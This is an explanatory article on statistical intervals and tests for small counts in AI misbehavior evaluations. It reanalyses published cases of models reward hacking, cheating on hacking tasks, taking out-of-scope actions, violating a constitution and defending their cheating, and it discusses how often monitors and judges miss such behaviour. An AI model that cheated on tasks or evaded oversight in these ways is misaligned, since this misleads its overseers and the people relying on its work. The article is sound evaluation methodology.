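Reading three transcripts takes little time and removes the false alarms, as long as the reader judges them correctly. The only correction left is to divide by the judge's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 80% and the reader confirms all three events, the estimate is 7.5%/0.80 = 9.4%, with a Wilson interval of 3.2% to 24.8%. If the reader confirms only one, the estimate is 3.1%, with an interval of 0.6% to 16.1%.

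Any events that the judge missed are among the 37 transcripts it didn't flag, so reading the other three can't reveal them. If the judge's sensitivity were 20%, three confirmed events would suggest about 15 in total. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports roughly this sensitivity for a judge that monitored customer transactions handled by AI agents. That judge flagged nothing in one set of cases, and according to the paper, no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

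An upper limit can still be calculated if the sensitivity is known. With no flags in 40 trials, the one-sided upper limit of 7.2% rises to 9.0% if the sensitivity is 80% and to 36% if it is 20%.

To find missed events, someone has to read unflagged transcripts too. If 3 of 40 transcripts were flagged, it is best to read all 37 others. If the reader picks 10 of those at random and finds no missed events, the 37 could still contain as many as 8, at 95% confidence.

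### Two detection methods that each missed cases

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes two ways of finding runs in which a model cheated. One used a language model to monitor the transcripts. The other picked out runs with suspiciously high scores. Both raised many false alarms, so staff read the flagged runs.

METR compared the monitor with the high-score check on a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found the same 2 real cases, the monitor alone found 2 more, and the high-score check alone found 1 more. METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates. The same warning applies to its 0.7% figure for o3 on HCAST, which relied on the monitor.

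The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. The monitor caught 2 of the 3 cases that the high-score check found. If it catches two thirds of all cases, its 4 finds suggest a total of 6, one more than the 5 known cases. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* covers the same situation in medicine, with two tests and a confirmatory check only for people who test positive.

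These counts are too small for a reliable estimate, since the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 2 of 3 is 9% to 99%. The calculation also assumes that cases that one method misses are no harder for the other to find. If both methods tend to catch the obvious cases, the real total is higher than the estimate. METR found far more cheating when its staff read every run from three groups of tasks, because many attempts to cheat had failed and hadn't produced high scores.

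Even careful readers can disagree about what counts as an event. On one task, the agent often wrote code to read the answers to programming problems, wrongly believing it had access to them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that the behavior might not be cheating. Testers should settle such cases in a written definition before they start counting.

### Intervals for rates labeled by language models

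Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add the uncertainty about the judge to the interval. If people have checked the judge on m₁ real events and m₀ clean transcripts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. When p is small, the sensitivity term nearly vanishes, so most of the checking should go into clean transcripts. The paper also adds a few artificial successes and failures to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do. Suppose the judge caught 40 of 50 real events and cleared 95 of 100 clean transcripts. For 3 flags in 40 trials, the method then gives an interval of 0% to 21.2%.

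In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 human checks, corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates tested, while uncorrected intervals almost always missed it at most of those rates. The lowest rate tested, other than zero, was 5%.

Human labels may be more useful without the judge. With a true rate of 3.3% and our example judge, the corrected estimate has 2.8 times the variance of an estimate based only on human labels for the same number of randomly chosen trials, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of others. This follows from a condition that Lee and colleagues derive. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and none did better than human labels alone.

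Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of labels differently. It takes the judge's rate over many trials and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and people's labels on a random subset. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

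For rare behavior, the basic version can still be worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose a judge flags 32 of 400 trials, or 8%. On another 100 trials that people also label, it flags 8, but only 3 of those are real, and it misses 1 other real event. The judge's rate there is 8% and the human rate is 4%, so the corrected estimate is 8% − (8% − 4%) = 4%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone also give 4%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. A refined version reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative.

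Arawjo, whose software includes this method, warns against running statistical tests on uncorrected judge labels, even when the judge agrees well with people. The software requires at least 50 judged items and 15 human labels. But if the true rate is 7.5%, 15 random transcripts will contain no misbehavior 31% of the time, in which case they can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses it.

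A judge that has missed nothing so far (an observed sensitivity of 100%) can still miss events later. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for this by drawing the flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity at random from their Jeffreys posteriors and correcting the flagged rate in each draw.

Reusing a judge's error rates from another model saves effort but is risky, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. When one judge graded biology answers, this value was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Using the same error rates for both models reversed which one appeared more accurate.

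Testers often include many known examples of misbehavior among the transcripts they check, to measure the judge's sensitivity. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid with such a sample if the judge's error rates stay the same, but prediction-powered inference becomes biased.

### Stopping at the third event

Suppose testers had not fixed the number of trials in advance, as the binomial intervals assume, but had decided to continue until the third event, which came on trial 40. The Clopper-Pearson method then rejects a candidate rate as too high if the third event would rarely take 40 trials or more to appear. This happens when there are at most 2 events in the first 39 trials, so the upper limit solves

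P(at most 2 events in 39 trials) = 0.025

The upper limit is 17.3% if testing stopped at the third event, compared with 20.4% for a fixed 40 trials. The lower limit is 1.6% in both cases, because reaching the third event within 40 trials is the same as seeing at least 3 events in 40.

Under this stopping rule, the observed rate is too high on average, because testing always ends with an event. If the true rate is 5%, the observed rate averages 7.2%. Haldane (1945) proved in *On a method of estimating frequencies* that subtracting one from both the number of events and the number of trials removes the bias. For 3 events in 40 trials, this gives 2/39, or 5.1%.

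Stopping after a set number of events can be a sensible plan, because it gives about the same relative precision for any low rate. If testers fixed the number of trials instead, they would have to guess the rate first to choose a number that gives the precision they want, as Haldane noted in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945).

Changing the plan after seeing the results is more harmful. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 5%. This takes 59 trials with no events, 93 with one or 124 with two. The developer runs 59 trials, extends the test to 93 if any event occurs, and extends it again to 124 if more than one has occurred by then. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the developer will wrongly claim that it is lower 9.3% of the time, even though each test alone has an error rate of at most 5%.

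### Intervals that stay valid however long testing continues

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rate. Testers can therefore stop whenever they like. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this simultaneous coverage is equivalent to having the stated coverage under every possible stopping rule.

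One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets $1 against each candidate rate. After each trial, we calculate the value of each bet by averaging the probability of the results so far over all rates from 0 to 100%, then dividing by the probability of those results at the candidate rate. If the candidate is the true rate, the bet is fair and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval excludes a candidate once the bet against it reaches $20.

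Averaged over all rates, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1). The interval after n trials therefore contains the rates at which the observed count has a binomial probability above

1/(20 × (n + 1))

For 40 trials, this threshold is 0.12%, and the interval for 3 events runs from 0.5% to 27.8%. This interval is about 45% wider than the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval because it allows testing to stop at any time. With no events, the upper limit is 15.4%, compared with 8.8% for Clopper-Pearson.

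Recent methods use other information to reduce the testing or human labeling needed. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' results to predict how a new model will answer each benchmark question and to choose which questions to ask. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from LLM judges to decide which items people should check. This method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Both numbers are far larger than a few dozen trials.

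### Publishing the worst scenario

Suppose testers run 20 scenarios 40 times each, and the true rate is 2% in all of them. Each scenario has a 4.6% chance of showing 3 or more events, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.954²⁰, or about 61%. The Wilson interval for 3 of 40 starts at 2.6%, which is above the true rate. On average, the scenario with the most events has an observed rate of 6.9%, more than three times its true rate.

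Reporting only the best scenario can make misbehavior look rarer than it is. If 20 scenarios each have a true rate of 10%, there is a 26% chance that at least one shows no events in 40 trials. A developer who reports only that scenario would claim an upper bound of 7.2%.

The simplest remedy is to report every scenario, including those with no events, so readers can see how unusual the worst one is. In the example with true rates of 2%, all 800 trials together would contain about 16 events, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.2% to 3.2% for the average rate.

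If testers want to draw attention to one scenario, they can widen its interval to allow for the selection. For 20 independent scenarios, the Šidák correction raises the confidence level of each interval from 95% to 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%. Arawjo's software also uses this correction for multiple comparisons. All 20 intervals then contain their true rates at once at least 95% of the time, so whichever interval the testers choose contains its true rate at least that often. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 of 40 trials widens to 0.5% to 28.2%.

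Rerunning the chosen scenario avoids the need for a wider interval. If the true rate is 2%, another 40 trials will show 3 or more events only 4.6% of the time. The interval should use only the new trials, because including the original 40 would reintroduce the selection bias. Similarly, if researchers rewrite a scenario until it produces misbehavior, their estimate of its rate should exclude the trials that led them to stop rewriting.

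## What do published small counts show once intervals are drawn?

Published counts are often enough to show that a model misbehaves, but small ones rarely show which of two models misbehaves more. For example, 3 events in 40 trials is not clearly different from none in 40. Some evaluators publish only a percentage, which isn't enough to compute an interval.

### Eight counts from 2025 and 2026

Three of the counts come from the RE-Bench task on which o3 often cheats by copying the finished weights. METR tried four added instructions, with 20 runs of each. When the instruction presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The other two counts, from an independent replication published by BlueDot, are 10 of 10 runs of the original task and 3 of 10 runs with a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification.

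Two more counts come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its tests of hacking skill, models look for hidden strings in simulated systems and must follow set rules. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (The Decoder) reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI also reviewed 122 runs by seven models with internet access and no filters against cyber misuse, and found out-of-scope actions in 10.

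In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under each of three prompts. The strictest prompt included a list of forbidden behaviors and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, so the other 14 each had 0 such passes in 23 runs.

The last two counts come from an independent audit of Claude models against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how they should behave. The auditor split the constitution into 205 testable rules and had another model try to provoke violations in conversations of up to 30 turns. The audit confirmed violations in 4 of 205 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 of 238 with Claude Opus 4.6.

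| Model and test | Events/trials | Observed rate | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 14 models, passes by cheating under the strictest prompt | 0/23 | 0% | 0% to 14.3% | 0% to 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, constitution audit | 4/205 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 4.9% | 0.5% to 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constitution audit | 7/238 | 2.9% | 1.4% to 5.9% | 1.2% to 6.0% |
| Seven models, out-of-scope actions | 10/122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
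| GPT-5.4, cheating on hacking tasks | 67/475 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% | 11.1% to 17.6% |
| o3, warned of disqualification | 3/10 | 30% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| o3, told of real-world stakes | 14/20 | 70% | 48.1% to 85.5% | 45.7% to 88.1% |
| o3, original task | 10/10 | 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% |

None of these counts was published with an interval. The limits in the table assume the runs are independent, so where testers ran the same few scenarios repeatedly, the interval for the misbehavior rate across a broader range of scenarios should be wider.

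### Which conclusions hold up

One genuine event is enough to show that a model can misbehave. AISI's finding that all five models in its hacking comparison cheated is therefore well supported, since even the model with the lowest rate, Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%, cheated in 37 runs.

METR's conclusion that o3 often plans to cheat despite the stated stakes also holds, because even the lower Clopper-Pearson limit is 46%. The data don't quite show that o3 does so in most runs, since both intervals extend below 50%. METR counted plans to cheat in o3's first response and expected the model to notice that the scenario was contrived. OpenAI's usage filter blocked some attempts, which METR repeated. If the filter was more likely to block attempts that involved cheating, the true rate is higher than the observed rate.

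In another METR check, o3 answered "no" all 10 times it was asked whether a particular cheating plan followed the user's intentions. The lower limit on its rate of "no" answers is 69%, which is good evidence about that plan on that task but little evidence about other cases. METR found that o3 reliably defended its cheating on some other tasks, and UK AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

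The count of 10 runs out of 122 combines seven models. Those runs contained 19 out-of-scope actions, but they count as 10 events because actions within one run are related. The press report names two models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If all 10 runs came from those two and each of the seven models had the same number of runs, the combined rate for the two would be about 29%. The other five would have no events in about 87 runs, with a one-sided upper bound of 3.4%. The pooled rate of 8.2% would then be a poor estimate for any of the seven.

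For the 14 models with no cheated passes under the strictest prompt, the one-sided upper bound is 12.2%, so any one of them could still pass by cheating in about one run in eight. The title *Every Model Cheats* slightly overstates the data, because one model didn't cheat under the ordinary prompt, although 23 runs without cheating don't show that it never would.

In the constitution audit, Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest violation rate of the seven models tested, but its interval is nearly the same as Opus 4.6's. The improvement is much clearer against the older Claude Sonnet 4, which had 30 confirmed violations in 200 conversations, with a Wilson interval of 10.7% to 20.6%.

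METR also tested a classifier that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 earlier o3 queries and gave METR the 15 with the highest scores, plus 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged examples contained reasoning about cheating. This is good evidence that the highest scores are reliable, but 10 random examples are too few to show how much the classifier misses. Even if none of the 10 involved cheating, about 26% of the remaining queries, or roughly 700, could.

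### When only a percentage is available

A percentage alone isn't enough to calculate an interval, because the width also depends on the number of trials. A rate of 0.8% could be 2 events in 250 trials, with a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 2.9%, or 8 in 1,000, with an interval of 0.4% to 1.6%.

Readers can often recover the count from a published rate if they know the number of trials. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* states that each model in AISI's comparison had 475 runs. GPT-5.5's rate of 11.4% must be 54 events, because 53 would round to 11.2% and 55 to 11.6%. This works for simple rates reported to one decimal place from tests of fewer than about 1,000 trials.

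Readers can't recover the counts behind the rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* without knowing how many variants each scenario had. The tracker, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates include 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. Since 1.1% isn't, at least some scenarios must have had more than one.

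Gray Swan calculates intervals, and Faisal quotes one for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That is about as wide as a Wald interval from 140 independent runs. Opus 5.5's rate is clearly lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%. The comparison with Gemini 4 Neon is much closer, since the Opus interval ends just below Neon's 8.0% and Neon's own rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of runs, is an exception to the headline that OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than rivals.

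METR's figure of 0.7% for o3's cheating across its HCAST software tasks has the same limitation, because METR gives neither the number of events nor the number of runs.

The number of trials matters even more when a report finds no events, because there is no rate from which to judge the test's precision. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no sabotage of safety research by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether the upper bound on the sabotage rate is 26%, as it would be for 10 runs, or 1%, as it would be for 300.

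Refusals make the denominator harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview frequently refused to take part in the research, and a model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it unnoticed. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately. If a model refused half of 100 runs and sabotaged none of the rest, the upper bound on its sabotage rate when it does take part would be 5.8%, not 3.0%.

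### Testing whether two small counts differ

Suppose one model misbehaves in 3 of 40 trials and another in 0 of 40. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising this split would be if the two models had the same true rate. There are 3 events among 80 trials, and if the models don't differ, any 3 of the 80 trials are equally likely to be the events. The probability that all three belong to the first model is

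40/80 × 39/79 × 38/78 = 0.12

The opposite result, with all three events from the second model, would be equally unlikely. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of 0.24. If two equally safe models produced three events between them, all three would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

If one model misbehaves in 0 of 40 trials, another must misbehave in at least 6 of 40 for the difference to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A count of 5 gives p = 0.055, and a count of 6 gives p = 0.026. If the first model misbehaved in 3 of 40 trials, the other would need 11.

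With these thresholds, a test of this size will usually miss a real difference. A model with a true misbehavior rate of 7.5% produces 6 or more events in fewer than 8% of 40-trial tests, so even a comparison with a model that never misbehaves would almost always be inconclusive. Detecting this difference 80% of the time takes 104 trials per model.

An interval for the difference shows how large it could be. In 1998 Robert Newcombe proposed building one from the two Wilson intervals. If p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates, l₁ and l₂ the lower Wilson limits, and u₁ and u₂ the upper limits, the interval for the difference is

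lower = p₁ − p₂ − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = p₁ − p₂ + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The difference between two models' rates shrinks if the first rate is lower or the second is higher. Its lower limit therefore combines the distance from the first observed rate down to that rate's lower limit with the distance from the second observed rate up to that rate's upper limit. For 3 of 40 against 0 of 40, the interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 19.9 percentage points, so the first model's true rate could be nearly 20 points higher than the second's or slightly lower. An inconclusive result like this is not evidence that the models are equally safe.

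Python computes both results:

```python
from scipy.stats import fisher_exact
from statsmodels.stats.proportion import confint_proportions_2indep

fisher_exact([[3, 37], [0, 40]]).pvalue                     # 0.24
confint_proportions_2indep(3, 40, 0, 40, method="newcomb")  # -0.025 to 0.199
```

Newcombe's interval and Fisher's test can disagree near the threshold. For 5 of 40 against 0 of 40, Newcombe's interval runs from 1.3 to 26.1 percentage points and so excludes zero, although Fisher's p-value is 0.055. Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, and with small counts the actual rate is usually well below that. Newcombe's interval is designed for only approximately 95% coverage.

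Several published claims about prompts depend on comparisons of this size. METR found that telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a nearly negligible effect. With 20 runs per prompt, a test could easily miss a moderate effect. For example, a drop from 20 of 20 to 16 of 20 gives p = 0.11.

Kouremetis reports that prompts against cheating increased cheating in four of the 22 models. With 23 runs per model under each prompt, a rise from 0 to 4 gives p = 0.11, and a rise from 0 to 5 gives p = 0.049. Among 22 models, some would probably show a small increase by chance. The overall drop in cheating, from 33.0% to 8.5%, is much more certain. If those are shares of all 506 runs under each prompt, the count fell from 167 to 43.

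### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the matter

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is usually significant at the 5% level, but it can also be significant when they do.

If both observed rates have the same standard error, s, each interval extends 1.96s on either side of its rate, so the intervals separate only when the rates are at least 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, because errors in the same direction partly cancel. The difference is therefore significant once it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41s = 2.77s. Requiring the intervals to separate is a stricter test, with an error rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

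The Wilson interval is 7.1% to 29.1% for 6 of 40 and 0% to 8.8% for 0 of 40. These intervals overlap, yet Fisher's test gives p = 0.026. The same happens with larger counts in AISI's hacking comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 43 of 475 runs (9.1%), with a Wilson interval of 6.8% to 12.0%. This overlaps GPT-5.4's interval of 11.3% to 17.5%, but the p-value is about 0.02, and Newcombe's interval for the difference is 1.0 to 9.2 percentage points.

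That result needs some caution, because five models make ten pairs, and comparing all ten gives more chances to find a small p-value. A simple correction, multiplying the p-value by 10, raises it to 0.2. The gap between GPT-5.4 (67 events) and Claude Mythos Preview (37 events) holds up after the same correction, which raises its p-value from about 0.003 to about 0.03. Both calculations assume that the 475 runs are independent.

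*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives 95% Wilson intervals for how often models exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring. All six models compared did this more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Those three results still add to the evidence, because if effort made no difference, all six models would change in the same direction only about once in 32 experiments.

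In two of their eight test settings, the researchers measure a difference between two rates. One of these settings checks whether a customer-service model leaves out a feedback link more often for an angry customer than for a friendly one. The researchers count negative differences as zero, which raises the average. If a model left out the link 10% of the time for both customers, with 100 runs each, the measured effect would average about 1.7 percentage points instead of zero. A Wilson interval describes a single rate, so a difference needs an interval such as Newcombe's, calculated before setting negative values to zero.

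### Simulated comparisons of two models

Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for comparing two models. They used the same setup as in their single-model simulations but drew a separate true rate for each model. They tested intervals for the difference between the two rates and for the odds ratio, where a model's odds are its rate divided by one minus its rate.

The standard interval for the difference extends the Wald formula to two models, with a standard error of

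√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This interval's coverage was far below the nominal level in small tests. When both models score 0 of 40, it runs from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved that they misbehave at the same rate. Newcombe's interval runs from −8.8 to 8.8 points. The paper mentions Newcombe's method as a better alternative but does not test it, calling it harder to implement and unavailable in standard libraries. The statsmodels function above now makes it easy to compute.

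For the odds ratio, the researchers inverted Fisher's test, much as the Clopper-Pearson method inverts a binomial test. These intervals guarantee at least their nominal coverage but were too wide, especially in small tests. Credible intervals based on uniform priors came close to nominal coverage for both measures at every test size. As in the single-model simulations, though, the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used for the priors, and few of the simulated pairs had two low rates.

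The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model has a higher true rate of misbehavior than the other. With uniform priors and counts of 3 of 40 and 0 of 40, that probability is 94% for the first model. This looks much stronger than p = 0.24, partly because that p-value counts extreme results in both directions. The one-sided p-value is 0.12.

The rest of the gap comes from the priors. The paper cites a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that Fisher's one-sided test matches a Bayesian analysis with extremely cautious priors. In this example, those priors add one clean trial to the first model's results and one event to the second's, which brings the two rates closer together. The probability that the first model is worse then falls to 88%, which is exactly one minus the one-sided p-value.

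Testers usually run both models on the same scenarios. Hard scenarios tend to affect both models, so comparing the models scenario by scenario removes some of the noise. In another simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, a credible interval that accounted for this pairing had good coverage, while every non-Bayesian method they tried had poor coverage in small tests.

With rare events, pairing may add little. McNemar's exact test uses only the scenarios on which the models differ and treats each one as a fair coin toss. If the first model misbehaves on three scenarios and the second on none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, almost the same as the p-value from Fisher's test. Getting below 0.05 again takes 6 events against none.

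### A published pair that does differ

The replication of METR's o3 result has only 10 runs per prompt, but the drop from 10 of 10 to 3 of 10 is still clear. If the warning had no effect, the probability that all 7 honest runs would come from the same prompt is 0.3% (Fisher's test). Newcombe's interval for the reduction is 29 to 89 percentage points.

The tester tried four changes to the prompt, and only the warning worked. Multiplying the p-value by four to allow for this gives 0.012, which still supports the conclusion that the warning reduced detected cheating on this task. The size of the reduction remains very uncertain, and other tasks might give a different result. The runs were labeled by a language model judge whose accuracy had been checked only a few times. If the warning made o3 hide its cheating better, the judge might have mistaken some of it for honest work.

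### How to report a small count

A useful report gives the count and the number of trials, then names the interval and its confidence level. It also explains how the testers chose the scenarios, how often they ran each one, when they stopped and who labeled the results. For 0 of 40, the interval might become "one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound 7.2%", provided that the testers had planned a one-sided bound. For 3 of 40, a complete report can fit into one sentence:

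> The model hid a message from its user in 3 of 40 trials (7.5%; 95% Wilson interval 2.6% to 19.9%). Each trial used a different scenario, drawn at random from our stock of 500. We fixed the number of trials in advance, and two people read and labeled every transcript.
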